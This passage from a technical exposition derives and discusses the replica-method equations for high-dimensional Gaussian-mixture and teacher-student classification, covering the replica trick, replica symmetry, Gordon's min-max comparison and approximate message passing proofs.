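- the eigenvalues $\sigma_i$ of the covariance matrix of the classifier's features $x$,
- the covariance $c_i$ between $\nu$ and the component of $x$ along the $i$th eigenvector.

The list of $\sigma_i$ is the feature spectrum, and the list of $c_i$ is the teacher's projection on it. Nothing else about the teacher's features affects the predicted loss and error. Two data sets with the same spectrum can have very different learning curves, for instance if the label depends mainly on high-variance directions in one and on low-variance directions in the other.

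With a ridge penalty of strength $\lambda$, the penalty equations are

$$V=\frac1d\sum_i\frac{\sigma_i}{\lambda+\hat V\sigma_i},\qquad m=\hat m\sum_i\frac{c_i^2}{\lambda+\hat V\sigma_i},$$

$$Q=\sum_i\frac{\hat m^2c_i^2\sigma_i+\hat Q\sigma_i^2/d}{(\lambda+\hat V\sigma_i)^2}.$$

The vector $c$ has the same role as the class mean in a mixture. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues write the same equations with the ratio $p/d$ of teacher features to classifier features as a separate factor; here the definition of $c_i$ includes that factor.

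For the loss equations, take two independent standard Gaussian variables $s$ and $\xi$ and set

$$\nu=\sqrt\tau\,s,\qquad\omega=\frac{m}{\sqrt\tau}\,s+\sqrt{Q-\frac{m^2}{\tau}}\;\xi,\qquad h=\operatorname{prox}_{V\ell}(\omega),\qquad f=\frac{h-\omega}{V},$$

where the proximal operator uses the label $y=f_0(\nu)$. The part of $\omega$ proportional to $s$ is what the classifier has learned about the teacher, and the part with $\xi$ is noise. Then

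$$\hat V=\frac\alpha V\big(1-\mathbb E[h']\big),\qquad\hat Q=\alpha\,\mathbb E[f^2],\qquad\hat m=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt\tau}\,\mathbb E[sf]+\frac{m\hat V}{\tau},$$

where $h'$ is the derivative of the proximal operator with respect to $\omega$. The same iteration solves the system.

The training loss is again the average of $\ell(y,h)$. Test errors follow from the joint Gaussian distribution of $\nu$ and $\omega$. Two cases have simple formulas. For ridge regression with a linear teacher, $y=\nu$, the mean squared error on fresh data is $\tau+Q-2m$, and the training value is again smaller by the factor $(1+V)^2$. For a sign teacher and a classifier that takes the sign of its score, the test error is

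$$\frac1\pi\arccos\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{\tau Q}}\right).$$

The fraction inside is the correlation between the classifier's score and the teacher's projection. A correlation of zero gives an error of 50%, and a correlation of one gives no error.

With a linear teacher, $\tau$ is the average of $y^2$ and $c$ is the average of $yx$, so both inputs to the equations can be computed directly from the labelled data. The equations can therefore be applied to the two clouds of the worked example by treating them as a single Gaussian cloud with the same overall covariance. The pooled variance is $\tfrac32$ along $\mu$ and $\tfrac12$ in every other direction, $c$ equals $\mu$, and $\tau=1$. At $\alpha=2$ with a vanishing penalty, the equations give $V=1$, $m=\tfrac23$ and $Q=1$. This $Q$ is the earlier within-class variance, $\tfrac59$, plus $\tfrac49$ for the distance between the class averages.

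The mean squared error on fresh data is then $1+1-\tfrac43=\tfrac23$ and the training loss is $\tfrac1{12}$, exactly as for the mixture. But the single cloud's classification error, the probability that score and projection have opposite signs, is $\arccos(\tfrac23)/\pi$, about 26.8%, while the true test error is 18.6%. The two differ because the single cloud's labels are Gaussian numbers, many of them close to zero, whereas the real labels are always $+1$ or $-1$.

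## How the replica method gives the equations

The equations for $m$, $Q$ and $V$ come from calculating the minimum of the training objective, averaged over random data sets. Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues do this calculation with the replica method for any number of classes. With two classes and labels $\pm1$, every order parameter is a single number, so the steps are easier to follow.

The method is not a proof, because it swaps limits without showing that the order doesn't matter, extends a formula from whole numbers to fractions, and assumes a symmetry.

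### From a minimum to an average

Write the training objective as a cost,

$$C(w)=\sum_{i=1}^n\ell\Big(y_i,\frac{w\cdot x_i}{\sqrt d}+b\Big)+\lambda\,r(w),$$

and keep the offset $b$ fixed until the end. Instead of looking for the minimum directly, the method considers weights drawn at random from the Gibbs distribution:

$$P_\beta(w)=\frac{e^{-\beta C(w)}}{Z_\beta},\qquad Z_\beta=\int e^{-\beta C(w)}\,dw.$$

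In physics, $C$ would be an energy, $1/\beta$ the temperature and $Z_\beta$ the partition function. Weights with a lower cost are more likely, and increasingly so as $\beta$ grows. For a single weight with cost $\tfrac12(w-3)^2$, the Gibbs distribution is a Gaussian with mean 3 and variance $1/\beta$, so at large $\beta$ nearly every draw lies close to the minimum. As $\beta\to\infty$, $-\tfrac1\beta\ln Z_\beta$ tends to the minimum cost, $\min_w C(w)$.

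The quantity to calculate is the free energy per feature,

$$F_\beta=-\lim_{d\to\infty}\frac{1}{\beta d}\,\mathbb E\ln Z_\beta,$$

where $\mathbb E$ averages over training sets and $n/d$ stays at $\alpha$. As $\beta\to\infty$ it should become the average minimum cost per feature.

This is the first exchange of limits. A trained classifier minimizes the cost for a finite number of features, so $\beta$ should go to infinity before $d$ does, but the calculation requires the opposite order. *Statistical Inference in Classification of High-dimensional Gaussian Mixture* (2024) explicitly assumes that both limits exist and that their order can be exchanged, and gives a strongly convex cost as a case where this holds. For a smooth loss with a ridge penalty, it holds because the curvature of $C$ lies between two positive constants, so $-\tfrac{1}{\beta d}\ln Z_\beta$ differs from the minimum cost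 per feature by an amount of order $(\ln\beta)/\beta$, however large $d$ is.

### Replacing the logarithm with copies

Averaging $\ln Z_\beta$ over data sets is hard because the logarithm of an integral does not split into one factor per example. Averaging $Z_\beta$ first and then taking the logarithm is much easier, but it gives the wrong answer. Suppose that $\ln Z_\beta$ is Gaussian across data sets, with mean $ud$ and variance $vd$. Then a typical data set has $\tfrac1d\ln Z_\beta\approx u$, but $\tfrac1d\ln\mathbb E[Z_\beta]=u+\tfrac v2$, because rare data sets with very large $Z_\beta$ dominate the average.

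The replica identity avoids this:

$$\mathbb E\ln Z=\lim_{N\to0}\frac1N\ln\mathbb E[Z^N].$$

It follows from $Z^N=1+N\ln Z+\dots$ for small $N$. In the Gaussian example, $\tfrac{1}{Nd}\ln\mathbb E[Z^N]=u+\tfrac{Nv}2$, which tends to the correct value $u$ as $N$ goes to zero.

The identity is exact, but physicists do not apply it rigorously. They calculate $\mathbb E[Z^N]$ for $N=1,2,3,\dots$, where $Z^N$ is the partition function of $N$ copies of the classifier, or replicas, that share one training set. They then take $N\to0$ in the resulting formula.

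The values of $\mathbb E[Z^N]$ at whole numbers $N$ do not determine its behaviour near $N=0$. For example, let $\ln Z$ be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 10, and multiply its density by $1+\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{10}\ln Z)$. Every $\mathbb E[Z^N]$ with whole $N$ stays the same, but the mean of $\ln Z$ moves from 0 to about 1.9. In this family of examples the shift never exceeds $\pi$, so it would vanish after division by $d$ as $d$ grows, but the method does not rule out a larger shift.

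### Averaging over the data

Label the copies $a=1,\dots,N$ and let $s^a=w^a\cdot x/\sqrt d+b$ be the score that copy $a$ gives to an example $x$. The examples are independent, so the average over the training set is the average over one example, raised to the power $n$:

$$\mathbb E[Z_\beta^N]=\int\prod_{a=1}^N dw^a\,e^{-\beta\lambda r(w^a)}\;\Big(\sum_k\rho_k\,\mathbb E\Big[\prod_{a=1}^N e^{-\beta\ell(y_k,s^a)}\;\Big|\;k\Big]\Big)^n.$$

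The weights do not change inside the inner average. For an example from class $k$, the $N$ scores are therefore jointly Gaussian, with means $m_k^a+b$ and covariances $Q_k^{aa'}$, where

$$m_k^a=\frac{w^a\cdot\mu_k}{\sqrt d},\qquad Q_k^{aa'}=\frac{w^{a\top}\Sigma_k\,w^{a'}}{d}.$$

The inner average depends on the $Nd$ weights only through these few overlaps. The copies are independent for a given training set, but averaging over training sets couples them because they all share the same examples.

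Only this step uses the assumption that the features are Gaussian. The calculation would be the same for non-Gaussian features as long as the scores were jointly Gaussian for the weights that matter.

### Order parameters and their conjugates

The next step groups the weights by their overlaps. A delta function enforces each definition, and writing it as an integral of an exponential introduces a conjugate variable:

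$$\delta\big(dQ-w^\top\Sigma w'\big)=\int\frac{d\hat Q}{2\pi i}\,e^{-\hat Q\,(dQ-w^\top\Sigma w')},$$

where $\hat Q$ runs along the imaginary axis. With one conjugate for every overlap, $\mathbb E[Z_\beta^N]$ becomes an integral of $e^{-d\,\Phi_N}$ over the overlaps and conjugates, up to factors that do not matter, with

$$\Phi_N=\sum_k\Big(\sum_a\hat m_k^am_k^a+\sum_{a\le a'}\hat Q_k^{aa'}Q_k^{aa'}\Big)-\alpha L_N-P_N.$$

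The loss part $L_N$ is the logarithm of the large bracket in the previous formula. The penalty part contains what remains of the weights:

$$P_N=\frac1d\ln\int\prod_adw^a\,e^{-\beta\lambda r(w^a)}\exp\Big\{\sum_k\Big(\sqrt d\sum_a\hat m_k^a\,\mu_k\cdot w^a+\sum_{a\le a'}\hat Q_k^{aa'}\,w^{a\top}\Sigma_kw^{a'}\Big)\Big\}.$$

This split is why the final equations fall into a loss group and a penalty group.

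The exponent grows with $d$ but the number of integration variables does not, so for large $d$ the stationary point of $\Phi_N$ dominates the integral. The conjugates are real at that point, although the integral runs over imaginary values. Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) justify this in *Are Gaussian Data All You Need?* by noting that $\Phi_N$ is holomorphic, so the integral does not depend on the path.

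This step exchanges limits a second time, because the stationary point appears when $d\to\infty$ at fixed $N$, while the replica identity requires $N\to0$ at fixed $d$.

### Replica symmetry and the limit of zero copies

There are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs of copies, and a table of overlaps cannot have zero rows. To continue, the method needs a form for the table that makes sense for any $N$. Replica symmetry supplies the simplest one, in which all copies are alike and all pairs are alike:

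$$m_k^a=m_k,\qquad Q_k^{aa}=Q_k+V_k,\qquad Q_k^{aa'}=Q_k\quad(a\neq a').$$

The conjugates take the same form, with $\hat m_k^a=\hat m_k$, $\hat Q_k^{aa}=-\tfrac12(\hat V_k-\hat Q_k)$ on the diagonal and $\hat Q_k^{aa'}=\hat Q_k$ off it.

$V_k$ equals $\tfrac{1}{2d}(w^a-w^{a'})^\top\Sigma_k(w^a-w^{a'})$, which is half the mean squared difference between two copies' scores on the same new example.

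Symmetry also separates the copies again. Their scores have the required means and covariances if

$$s^a=\omega_k+\sqrt{V_k}\,\zeta^a,\qquad\omega_k=m_k+b+\sqrt{Q_k}\,\xi,$$

where all copies share the standard Gaussian variable $\xi$ and each has its own independent $\zeta^a$. For a given $\xi$ the copies are independent, so the average of the product is a power:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\prod_ae^{-\beta\ell(y_k,s^a)}\;\Big|\;k\Big]=\mathbb E_\xi\big[I_k(\omega_k)^N\big],\qquad I_k(\omega)=\int\frac{dz}{\sqrt{2\pi V_k}}\,e^{-\beta\ell(y_k,z)-(z-\omega)^2/(2V_k)}.$$

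The number of copies now appears only as an exponent, so it can take any value. For small $N$, the loss part is $L_N\approx N\sum_k\rho_k\,\mathbb E\ln I_k(\omega_k)$.

The penalty part works the same way. The term that couples the copies is $\tfrac12\hat Q_k\,u^\top\Sigma_ku$, where $u=\sum_aw^a$. A Gaussian vector $\eta_k$ turns its exponential into an average of an exponential that is linear in the weights,

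$$e^{\frac12\hat Q_k\,u^\top\Sigma_ku}=\mathbb E_{\eta_k}\,e^{\sqrt{\hat Q_k}\;\eta_k\cdot\Sigma_k^{1/2}u}.$$

Given the noise vectors, the copies separate, and $P_N\approx\tfrac Nd\,\mathbb E\ln J(\eta)$ with

$$J(\eta)=\int dw\,\exp\Big\{-\beta\lambda r(w)-\tfrac12\sum_k\hat V_kw^\top\Sigma_kw+\sqrt d\sum_k\hat m_k\,\mu_k\cdot w+\sum_k\sqrt{\hat Q_k}\,\eta_k\cdot\Sigma_k^{1/2}w\Big\}.$$

The noise $\eta_k$ in the final equations therefore enters as a device for separating the copies.

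The products of overlaps and conjugates remain. Each class contributes $N$ diagonal terms and $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. Dividing by $N$ and letting $N\to0$ turns the number of pairs into $-\tfrac12$, and the free energy becomes

$$\beta F_\beta=\operatorname{extr}\Big\{\sum_k\Big[\hat m_km_k+\tfrac12\big(\hat Q_kV_k-\hat V_kQ_k-\hat V_kV_k\big)\Big]-\alpha\sum_k\rho_k\,\mathbb E\ln I_k(\omega_k)-\frac1d\,\mathbb E\ln J(\eta)\Big\}.$$

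Here "extr" means the value at the stationary point, where all derivatives vanish. When the number of pairs is negative, a maximum can become a minimum and vice versa, so the method uses the stationary point whichever kind it is.

### The zero-temperature limit

As $\beta$ grows, the copies gather around the minimum and $V_k$ shrinks like $1/\beta$. The other parameters have to scale with it for the limit to exist:

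$$V_k\to\frac{V_k}{\beta},\qquad\hat V_k\to\beta\hat V_k,\qquad\hat m_k\to\beta\hat m_k,\qquad\hat Q_k\to\beta^2\hat Q_k,$$

while $m_k$ and $Q_k$ stay as they are. The powers follow from the role of each conjugate. $\hat V_k$ is a stiffness and $\hat m_k$ a force, and the exponent $-\beta C$ multiplies both by $\beta$. $\hat Q_k$ is the variance of a random force, so it gains $\beta^2$.

After the rescaling, $V_k$ is $\beta$ times the variance of a copy's score around its average over the Gibbs distribution. In the worked example of two round clouds at $\alpha=2$, $V=1$. At $\beta=1000$, the difference between two copies' scores on a fresh input has variance $2V/\beta=0.002$, so the scores typically differ by about 0.04. A single example can easily shift a score that fluctuates easily, which is why $V_k$ also measures sensitivity in the proximal operator.

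The integral in the loss part now has $\beta$ in front of its whole exponent:

$$I_k(\omega)=\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{2\pi V_k}}\int dz\,\exp\Big\{-\beta\Big[\ell(y_k,z)+\frac{(z-\omega)^2}{2V_k}\Big]\Big\}.$$

For large $\beta$, only the $z$ with the smallest bracket matters. That $z$ is $h_k=\operatorname{prox}_{V_k\ell}(\omega)$, and $-\tfrac1\beta\ln I_k(\omega)$ tends to the smallest value of the bracket, the Moreau envelope $M_k(\omega)$. The square loss shows the convergence explicitly:

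$$-\frac1\beta\ln I_k(\omega)=\frac{(y_k-\omega)^2}{2(1+V_k)}+\frac{\ln(1+V_k)}{2\beta}.$$

The first term is the envelope and the second disappears.

In the same way, $-\tfrac1\beta\ln J(\eta)$ tends to the minimum value of the random minimisation problem whose solution is $g$. Call this minimum $A(\eta)$. The term $\hat V_kV_k$ does not grow with $\beta$, so it drops out after division by $\beta$, leaving

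$$F=\operatorname{extr}\Big\{\sum_k\Big[\hat m_km_k+\tfrac12\big(\hat Q_kV_k-\hat V_kQ_k\big)\Big]+\alpha\sum_k\rho_k\,\mathbb E[M_k(\omega_k)]+\frac1d\,\mathbb E[A(\eta)]\Big\}.$$

### Setting the derivatives to zero

A small shift of the minimiser does not change the objective to first order, so the envelope has derivative $-f_k$ with respect to $\omega$ and $-\tfrac12f_k^2$ with respect to $V_k$, where $f_k=(h_k-\omega_k)/V_k$. Substituting $w=g$ into each term of $A$ gives its derivatives. Each parameter then gives one equation.

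| Derivative with respect to | Resulting equation |
|---|---|
| $m_k$ | $\hat m_k=\alpha\rho_k\,\mathbb E[f_k]$ |
| $V_k$ | $\hat Q_k=\alpha\rho_k\,\mathbb E[f_k^2]$ |
| $Q_k$ | $\hat V_k=-\alpha\rho_k\,\mathbb E[f_k\xi]/\sqrt{Q_k}$ |
| $b$ | $\sum_k\rho_k\,\mathbb E[f_k]=0$ |
| $\hat m_k$ | $m_k=\mathbb E[g\cdot\mu_k]/\sqrt d$ |
| $\hat V_k$ | $Q_k=\mathbb E[g^\top\Sigma_kg]/d$ |
| $\hat Q_k$ | $V_k=\mathbb E[g\cdot\Sigma_k^{1/2}\eta_k]/(d\sqrt{\hat Q_k})$ |

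The loss equations come from differentiating with respect to the order parameters, and the penalty equations come from differentiating with respect to the conjugates.

Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues print the free energy with the signs of $\hat Q_kV_k$ and $\hat V_kQ_k$ reversed, and Adomaityte and colleagues repeat this in their scalar version. With those signs, the derivative with respect to $V_k$ would make $\hat Q_k$ the negative of a mean square, but both groups list the correct equation for $\hat Q_k$. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues give the correct signs in the corresponding formula for a single Gaussian.

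The worked example confirms the signs. At $\alpha=2$ with a vanishing penalty, $V=1$, $m=\tfrac23$ and $Q=\tfrac59$ give $\hat m_\pm=\pm\tfrac16$, $\hat Q_k=\tfrac16$ and $\hat V_k=\tfrac12$. The four parts of $F$, in the order of the formula, are

$$\tfrac29-\tfrac19+\tfrac13-\tfrac5{18}=\tfrac16.$$

With no penalty, the minimum cost per feature is $\alpha$ times the training loss, which also gives $2\times\tfrac1{12}=\tfrac16$. The reversed signs would give $\tfrac7{18}$.

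### The training loss

The trained weights depend on the training examples, so the training loss is not an average over fresh Gaussian scores. The free energy gets around this problem, since differentiating $\ln Z_\beta$ with respect to $\beta$ produces the average cost. To pick out the loss without the penalty, give the loss its own inverse temperature $\beta_\ell$. Then

$$-\frac1d\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\beta_\ell}\,\mathbb E\ln Z=\frac1d\,\mathbb E\Big\langle\sum_i\ell(y_i,s_i)\Big\rangle,$$

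where the angle brackets denote an average over the Gibbs distribution. As $\beta\to\infty$, the right-hand side becomes $\alpha$ times the training loss.

On the left, every order parameter also depends on $\beta_\ell$. These indirect changes have no effect, because the free energy is stationary in all of them. Only the explicit $\beta_\ell$ inside $I_k$ counts, and differentiating it gives

$$\alpha\sum_k\rho_k\,\mathbb E\left[\frac{\int dz\;\ell(y_k,z)\,e^{-\beta[\ell(y_k,z)+(z-\omega_k)^2/(2V_k)]}}{\int dz\;e^{-\beta[\ell(y_k,z)+(z-\omega_k)^2/(2V_k)]}}\right].$$

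At large $\beta$ the ratio of integrals picks out $z=h_k$. The training loss is therefore $\sum_k\rho_k\,\mathbb E[\ell(y_k,h_k)]$.

A similar method gives the average of any other function $\varphi(y,s)$ of the training scores. Adding $t\,\varphi(y,s)$ to the loss, calculating $F$ and differentiating at $t=0$ gives $\alpha\sum_k\rho_k\,\mathbb E[\varphi(y_k,h_k)]$, so the training scores in class $k$ have the distribution of $h_k$. Setting $\varphi$ to 1 for a wrong sign and 0 otherwise gives the training error, although a proof requires extra care because this function has a jump. This method isn't necessary for the test error, because the weights are independent of a fresh example.

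### Labels from a teacher

Pesce and colleagues carry out the same calculation for a mixture of Gaussian clouds in which a teacher, not the cloud, determines the label. Each example now has the teacher's projection as well as the $N$ scores, and all $N+1$ numbers are jointly Gaussian within a cloud. The mean and variance of this projection in each cloud are fixed inputs. Each cloud adds one order parameter, the covariance between the classifier's score and the projection, and its conjugate. In the loss part, the average over $\xi$ becomes an average over $\xi$ and the label, weighted by the probability of each label given $\xi$. In the penalty part, an additional term pulls the weights along $\Sigma_k\theta$, where $\theta$ is the teacher's vector. The rest of the calculation is unchanged, and a single cloud centred at zero gives the single-Gaussian equations. The printed equation for $\hat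 V$ lacks a minus sign.

### Why convexity supports replica symmetry

Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues justify replica symmetry by noting that, with a convex loss and a ridge penalty, every training set has exactly one best weight vector. At zero temperature all copies equal this vector, so every pair has the same overlap. Pesce and colleagues apply the idea of uniqueness to $\Phi_N$. Swapping two copies leaves $\Phi_N$ unchanged, so if it has only one stationary point, every swap must leave that point unchanged too, which makes it symmetric. They state without proof that convexity guarantees a single stationary point.

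The calculation takes place at finite temperature, where the copies are spread out, so the overlaps could in principle vary from pair to pair. Convexity limits this as well. With a ridge penalty, the Brascamp–Lieb inequality, which bounds fluctuations under distributions of the form $e^{-\text{convex}}$, gives for any one training set

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(Q_k^{aa'}\big)\le\frac{2}{\beta\lambda d}\;\Big\langle\frac{|\Sigma_kw|^2}{d}\Big\rangle.$$

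The average on the right stays finite as $d$ grows, so the variance falls as $1/d$ and the overlap is nearly the same for any two copies.

The overlap must also be the same across training sets. Barbier, Panchenko and Sáenz (2020), in *Strong replica symmetry for high-dimensional disordered log-concave Gibbs measures*, proved this for a broad class of convex costs, and for overlaps among any number of copies. Their theorem requires that the variables lie between $-1$ and $1$ and are statistically interchangeable, and that the fluctuations of the free energy are limited. A classifier's weights are unbounded, and they are not interchangeable when the features have different variances. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this case directly, but it makes replica symmetry very plausible here.

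Without a penalty, there may be no unique best weight vector. The usual remedy is to keep $\lambda$ positive throughout the calculation and let it go to zero at the end.

Convexity does nothing for the continuation from whole numbers to zero. That step remains a guess even when every copy agrees.

### What can go wrong with non-convex losses

A non-convex cost can have many separate valleys of almost equal depth. Two copies may settle in the same valley or in different ones, so their overlap varies from pair to pair. Physicists call this replica symmetry breaking. The symmetric form of the table is then wrong, and the correct form needs more parameters.

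The first problem with a non-convex loss appears in the proximal operator. For a smooth loss, the operator's slope is $1/(1+V\ell'')$, where $\ell''$ is the curvature of the loss at $h$. Convexity keeps this slope between 0 and 1. Where the loss curves downwards, the slope exceeds 1, and if $V\ell''$ reaches $-1$, the operator jumps. Suppose the loss counts mistakes, so that for the label $+1$ it is 1 when the score is negative and 0 otherwise. The operator then moves a score between $-\sqrt{2V}$ and 0 up to 0, but leaves a score below $-\sqrt{2V}$ where it is, because the penalty for moving it to 0 would be larger than the loss of 1 from the mistake.

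Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions*, proved that the replica-symmetric formula can hold without convexity. They studied a single Gaussian cloud with identity covariance and a teacher. Their theorem requires a proximal operator without jumps, which excludes the mistake-counting loss, and a stability condition that physicists call the replicon condition. In the notation used here, it is

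$$\alpha\;\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial\omega}\Big)^2\Big]\;\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial B_i}\Big)^2\Big]<1,$$

where $B_i$ is the total linear pull on weight $i$ in the random minimisation problem. Imagine two copies with slightly different weights. Different weights give different scores, different scores give different pulls, and these change the weights again. The left-hand side is the factor by which the squared difference grows in each round. If it is below 1, the copies come back together.

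This condition always holds when the loss and penalty are convex. The derivative of $f$ lies between $-1/V$ and 0 and averages $-\hat V/\alpha$, so the product of the first two factors is at most $\hat V/V$. The derivative of $g_i$ lies between 0 and $1/\hat V$ and averages $V$, so the last factor is at most $V/\hat V$. The product of all three factors is therefore at most 1. For the square loss with a vanishing ridge penalty, it equals $\alpha$ for $\alpha<1$ and $1/\alpha$ for $\alpha>1$, so it reaches 1 only at the double descent peak, $\alpha=1$.

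Some useful non-convex losses also pass. Vilucchio and colleagues used their theorem to prove that the non-convex Tukey loss does better than the convex Huber loss for regression when a fraction of the data is contaminated. The Huber loss grows linearly for large errors, while the Tukey loss levels off, so extreme outliers stop affecting the fit.

When the stability condition fails, the replica-symmetric formula is wrong, and the structure of the proof suggests that it underestimates the minimum loss. One half of the proof shows that the formula is a lower bound on this minimum, and the other half uses the stability condition to show that an algorithm reaches the bound. Without stability, the true minimum can lie above the bound, so the formula would predict a better fit to the training data than any weights can achieve.

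## What has been proved

Mathematicians have proved many of the replica method's results. For Gaussian data, they have proved that the method's equations are exact in the proportional limit. They have also proved that some non-Gaussian features, mainly random features, give the same training and test errors as Gaussian ones. For learned features, the proofs cover only networks trained for a single step.

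### Gordon's min-max comparison

Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues proved the single-Gaussian formulas with an inequality that goes back to the mathematician Yehoram Gordon. The training problem is hard because it contains an $n\times d$ matrix $X$ of random features. Gordon's comparison replaces this matrix with two random vectors, $g$ of length $n$ and $h$ of length $d$. All entries of $X$, $g$ and $h$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The comparison relates two problems:

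$$T_X=\min_w\max_u\big\{u^\top Xw+\psi(w,u)\big\},\qquad T_{g,h}=\min_w\max_u\big\{|w|\,g\cdot u+|u|\,h\cdot w+\psi(w,u)\big\}.$$

For every number $c$, the probability that $T_X<c$ is at most twice the probability that $T_{g,h}\le c$. If $w$ and $u$ range over convex sets, and $\psi$ is convex in $w$ and concave in $u$, then the probability that $T_X>c$ is also at most twice the probability that $T_{g,h}\ge c$. Under these conditions, if $T_{g,h}$ is almost certainly close to some value, $T_X$ is almost certainly close to it too.

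A small example shows how much this simplifies the problem. Fit coin-flip labels $y_i=\pm1$ with the square loss and no penalty, for $\alpha>1$. The cost has the required form because

$$\tfrac12\Big|y-\frac{Xw}{\sqrt d}\Big|^2=\max_u\Big\{u\cdot\Big(y-\frac{Xw}{\sqrt d}\Big)-\tfrac12|u|^2\Big\}.$$

After the replacement, only the lengths of $w$ and $u$ matter. Write $|w|^2=dQ$ and $|u|=t$. The best direction for $u$ contributes $t\,|y-\sqrt Q\,g|$, which is close to $t\sqrt{n(1+Q)}$, and the best direction for $w$ contributes $-t\sqrt Q\,|h|$, which is close to $-t\sqrt{dQ}$. Maximising over $t$ leaves a problem in one variable:

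$$\min_Q\;\frac d2\Big(\sqrt{\alpha(1+Q)}-\sqrt Q\Big)^2.$$

The minimum is $(n-d)/2$, which agrees with the textbook rule that fitting $d$ weights to $n$ pure-noise labels removes $d$ units of squared error. It occurs at $Q=1/(\alpha-1)$, the same $Q$ that the replica equations give.

The comparison concerns only the minimum cost, but applying it a second time locates the weights. When $w$ is restricted to vectors whose $|w|^2/d$ differs from $1/(\alpha-1)$ by more than some small amount, the simplified problem has a clearly higher minimum. The first inequality doesn't need convexity, so it applies even though the restricted set isn't convex, and it implies that the original problem also has a higher minimum on this set. The trained weights therefore lie outside the set, which means that their $|w|^2/d$ is within that small amount of $1/(\alpha-1)$.

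For other losses, the proof treats the scores as separate variables $z_i$ and adds a multiplier $u_i$ for each constraint $z_i=w\cdot x_i/\sqrt d$. Minimising over $z$ produces the Moreau envelope. With a teacher, the labels depend on the features, so the proof first separates the part of the data that determines the labels and applies the comparison to the independent remainder. This leaves a min-max problem in six scalar variables. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues proved that the problem is convex in three of the variables, concave in the other three, and has exactly one solution. Its optimality conditions are the replica equations written in different variables.

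Their proof also covers finite data sets. For small $\varepsilon$, the probability that the training loss or the test error misses its predicted value by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\,e^{-cn\varepsilon^4}.$$

Halving $\varepsilon$ at the same level of confidence therefore requires roughly sixteen times as many examples. The theorem gives no values for the constants $C$ and $c$, so we cannot use it to calculate how many examples are enough in practice. The exponential rate holds only under extra conditions, such as a loss that is a sum over examples and grows no faster than quadratically.

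The covariances must be positive definite with bounded eigenvalues, and the training objective must grow without limit as the weights do. The usual losses meet the second condition when combined with a ridge penalty. Logistic regression without a penalty does not meet it on separable data.

### Approximate message passing

Gordon's comparison handles one random matrix and one weight vector. In a mixture whose classes have different covariances, each class has its own random matrix and its own measure of weight size, $w^\top\Sigma_kw$. With more than two classes, the weights also form a matrix, and the cross-entropy loss mixes its rows. Earlier comparison proofs covered two clusters with a shared covariance, and several clusters with diagonal covariances and the square loss. Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues could not extend these proofs to the general case, so they used approximate message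 passing. According to a table of related work in Yaakoubi and colleagues, more recent Gordon-type proofs by Akhtiamov and colleagues (2024) and by Bosch and Panahi (2025) allow several means and covariances.

Approximate message passing is an iterative algorithm whose behaviour is exactly predictable in high dimensions. The simplest case is a single round cloud with variance 1, no offset and labels unrelated to the features. Let $A=X/\sqrt d$, so that $Aw$ holds the training scores, and fix $V$ and $\hat V$ at their values in the replica equations. Each round computes

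$$\omega^t=Aw^t-Vf^{t-1},\qquad f^t=\frac{\operatorname{prox}_{V\ell}(\omega^t)-\omega^t}{V},\qquad u^t=A^\top f^t+\hat Vw^t,$$

and then new weights

$$w^{t+1}=\arg\min_w\Big\{\lambda r(w)+\tfrac12\hat V|w|^2-u^t\cdot w\Big\}.$$

Each round computes scores from the weights, pulls from the scores, and new weights from the pulls. The terms $-Vf^{t-1}$ and $\hat Vw^t$ correct for using the same matrix $A$ in every round. Without them, each example's score would include a contribution from its own earlier pull on the weights. With them, the entries of $\omega^t$ and $u^t$ behave like fresh Gaussian noise in every round. A short recursion called state evolution gives their variances, and its fixed point satisfies the replica equations.

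If the iteration converges, its limit solves the training problem. At a fixed point, the first equation becomes $Aw=\omega+Vf=\operatorname{prox}_{V\ell}(\omega)$, so the training scores are the proximal operator applied to Gaussian numbers, as in the replica formulas. The weight update gives $\lambda\nabla r(w)=A^\top f$. Since $f$ is minus the slope of the loss at the training scores, this means the gradient of the cost is zero.

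The remaining step is to prove that the iteration converges. Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues start it with the variances at the solution of state evolution, so the variances stay constant and only the correlation between successive iterates can change. Because the proximal operators of convex functions never move two points further apart, this correlation rises until successive iterates coincide.

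For $K$ clusters, they place the $K$ random matrices in the diagonal blocks of one larger matrix and run the iteration on that matrix. Each block has its own correction terms, so each class has its own $Q_k$ and $V_k$.

### The assumptions of the mixture theorem

Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues prove their theorem under five assumptions.

- A1: The loss and the penalty are convex, and the cost grows without limit as the weights do. In addition, either the whole cost is strictly convex, or the loss is strictly convex and the penalty is the $\ell_1$ norm.
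- A2: The class covariances are positive definite, and their largest eigenvalues stay bounded.
- A3: The class means come from a probability distribution under which their lengths and overlaps stay finite on average.
- A4: $n$ and $d$ go to infinity at a fixed ratio $\alpha$, while the number of clusters $K$ stays finite.
- A5: The self-consistent equations have a solution, and it is unique.

The extra condition in A1 excludes the hinge loss with an $\ell_1$ penalty, because neither is strictly convex. Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues report that the formulas still work in simulations of such cases. A2 excludes raw MNIST images, whose corner pixels are always black and so have zero variance. A ridge penalty gives those pixels zero weight, so one can easily satisfy A2 by leaving them out.

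The other assumptions concern the data or the classifier, but A5 is that the equations have a unique solution. This has been proved for the single-Gaussian model. For the mixture, Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues expect a similar argument to work, since they can write the equations as the optimality conditions of a convex-concave problem, but they do not carry it out. Their evidence is that the numerical solutions agree with simulations. Anyone applying the theorem to a new data set therefore has to assume A5 without proof, although starting the numerical iteration from several different guesses is a reasonable check.

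The theorem has no finite-size bound either. The proof also omits the offset $b$, on the grounds that it can be treated similarly to $m$.

### Random features as a linear map plus noise

Both theorems assume Gaussian features, but random features are not Gaussian even when the raw inputs are. Their means and covariances still have a simple form, determined by three constants.

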